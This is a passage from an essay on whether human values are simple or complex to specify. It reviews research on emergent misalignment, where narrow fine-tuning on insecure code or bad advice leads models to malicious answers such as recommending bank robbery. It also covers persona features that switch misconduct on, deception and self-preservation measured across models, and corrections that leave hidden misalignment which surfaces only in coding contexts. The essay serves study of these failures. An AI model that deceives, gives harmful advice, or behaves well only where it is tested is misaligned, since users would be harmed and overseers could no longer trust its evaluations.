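where |N| and |q| are their lengths in bits and c is a constant for the program that runs the network. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one commenter put GPT-4 at about a thousand times the size of the human genome, which would be roughly 750 gigabytes. A limit that high excludes almost nothing anyone has proposed. It is also very loose, because the same network stores chemistry, French grammar and the plots of novels.

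Another commenter argued that if someone in 2000 had learned of a hundred-line Python program that specified human values perfectly, it would have shown that values are not very complex, but that a network as large as GPT-4 does not show this. Barnett agreed that simplicity was not his main point. He cared that programmers now had a description of human values they could use, however long it was.

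A very small network would be better evidence. A network with 100 million adjustable numbers, each stored in one byte, would take up 100 megabytes, about a seventh of the size of the genome. If it judged unfamiliar moral cases as well as thoughtful people do, it would put a useful upper limit on how much information human values require. The cases would have to be unfamiliar because a table of stock answers could handle the common ones. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have room for the values but know too little about medicine or law to judge well.

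The size of the network is also distinct from the length of the question. Someone can ask GPT-4 in a few words whether an outcome is good, so K(V′|N), the complexity of V′ given the network, is small. A few words are enough only because the network already contains the rest of the information needed to specify V′.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Researchers can also look at how good conduct is organised inside a network. If it consisted of many independent parts, damage to one should leave the others intact. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that the damage spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on examples of insecure computer code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of such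 answers was 20% on eight questions Betley's team picked out afterwards, but only 6% on 48 questions it had chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on the incorrect answers in any one field made models broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for quick ways to make money, and its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

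The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for being wrong, without giving it bad answers to copy. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model much less information about how to behave than a written example does. Wang and colleagues infer that general misconduct is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

To find that representation, they used a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, 2.1 million in this case, and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training. They then strengthened these one at a time in the original model and found the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it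 almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but had less effect on one trained on bad legal advice.

Other groups have also found that changing a small part of a model can make it misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues changed single features in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). When they traced the features back to a sample of web pages, they found stories about villains and domination.

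In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They then studied the copies' attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. Of the five heads that mattered most in each copy, three were the same in all of them. When the researchers replaced the five heads' contributions with those from the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. These rates come from just nine questions, with sixteen answers to each.

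Good conduct may be complex even if a few parts of a network can switch it off, because a simple switch can control something complex. A novelist can change a character's behaviour in every scene by deciding that he is a villain, and readers will know roughly what to expect because they have read about hundreds of villains. In the same way, K(misconduct | network) may be small because the network already contains knowledge of misconduct, although a full description of misconduct would be long.

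Good conduct also seems to need more than the absence of harmful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined features whose activity had fallen after the bad training. Several were connected with explaining things and giving advice. Restoring the strongest one brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, but weakening such features in the original model often did little harm. The features that protect against misconduct are therefore partly separate from those that drive it.

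### How far different kinds of misconduct go together

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen data sets and measured the increase in eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of a model's training to avoid counting what it had been taught directly.

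A single component accounted for 77.5% of the variation among the 104 results. Domingues and colleagues also calculated an effective number of dimensions,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variation that component i captures. This would be 8 if all the components were equally important and 1 if a single component captured everything. The answer was 1.63, compared with about 7.4 when the researchers shuffled the labels of the behaviours.

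The eight kinds of misconduct mostly rise together, but substantial differences remain. Many pairs of trained models scored identically on the standard eight-question test, yet 68% of those pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. The large differences were most often in deception. Each combination of model and data set was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

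*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Across 24 models and 37 behaviours, one general factor explained 60.2% of the variation, and the next factor explained 7.8%. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not vary with the rest. The general factor correlated at 0.72 with the models' capability, so about half of its variation may reflect capability.

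Like questionnaires about human values, these figures show which things vary together but not how long each would take to describe. A model might learn honesty, fairness and kindness as three complex values and still lose them all at once, because its training had presented them as the way one kind of character behaves.

### Rival explanations

Some researchers doubt that there is a general switch. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misconduct spreads to questions that resemble the training data. They used the model's internal activity before the bad training to measure how close 822 questions were to the training data. The closer a question was, the worse the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct across twelve experiments. They averaged the scores over groups of up to twenty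 questions, so the pattern is probably weaker for single questions.

The format of the training data mattered too. Li and colleagues wrote the same content both as advice and as code, and models trained on the code version had, on average, about half the misalignment rate of those trained on the advice version. For each misaligned model, they also found the direction in its internal activity that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones, and compared these directions between models. The directions for medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

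This is a serious problem for the idea of a universal direction of misconduct, but less of one for the narrower finding that a few parts control misconduct in a given model. It may also explain some of the agreement between studies, since Haseeb and Tahir's three data sets all consisted of advice. If Li and colleagues are right, good conduct isn't stored in one place, and a bad lesson does the most damage to whatever is most closely related to it.

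The effect is also less common than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open-weight models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both very large. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the task. By stopping earlier, the researchers could avoid it and keep an average of 93% of what the model had learned. On this evidence, a small error in training spreads widely only under certain conditions, which engineers can sometimes avoid.

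### How well corrections last

The most important question for Grace's argument is how easily people can undo such damage. OpenAI's result looks very encouraging, because 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment. Good behaviour apparently spreads from one subject to others as bad behaviour does, so people could repair a model without finding every fault separately.

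But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once. Most of this apparent recovery depended on the good and bad examples having answers of different lengths. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a reason to check whether OpenAI's result has the same cause.

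A correction can also hide an error without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. They looked well behaved on the usual tests but gave misaligned answers when an instruction placed them in a coding context. Misaligned answers were more frequent when the mixture contained more insecure code. The pattern appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

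In the simple model of drift, people removed a fixed share of all existing error each year. These experiments suggest that people remove only the errors they can see, and that the rest may build up where nobody is testing. The measured error could then fall while the total rose. A model can behave well on familiar tests and badly elsewhere because of what it was trained on, even if it isn't deceiving anyone on purpose.

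### A short statement for a capable reader

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, they are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement for situations the instructions don't cover.

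This looks like evidence, and is certainly a bet, that a few principles can replace many rules for a model that already has a great deal of knowledge. The document doesn't need to explain what harm is, because the models were trained on millions of descriptions of people being hurt. The same five phrases would have given almost no guidance to a machine without that knowledge.

The five values also leave a lot to decide. When a user wants help planning a dangerous solo climb, human agency conflicts with harm minimisation, and naming the two values doesn't settle which should take priority. Ross's duties have the same gap, and he too relied on judgement to fill it. In a model, that judgement comes from training, so a full description of how the model acts has to include what it learned there.

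The list is founded on faithfulness to human intent and is not meant to say what is good in life. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight. That instruction can be short because the people the model serves supply most of the content. Yudkowsky's thesis always allowed a similar kind of instruction, in which a machine learns its goal by looking at human beings.
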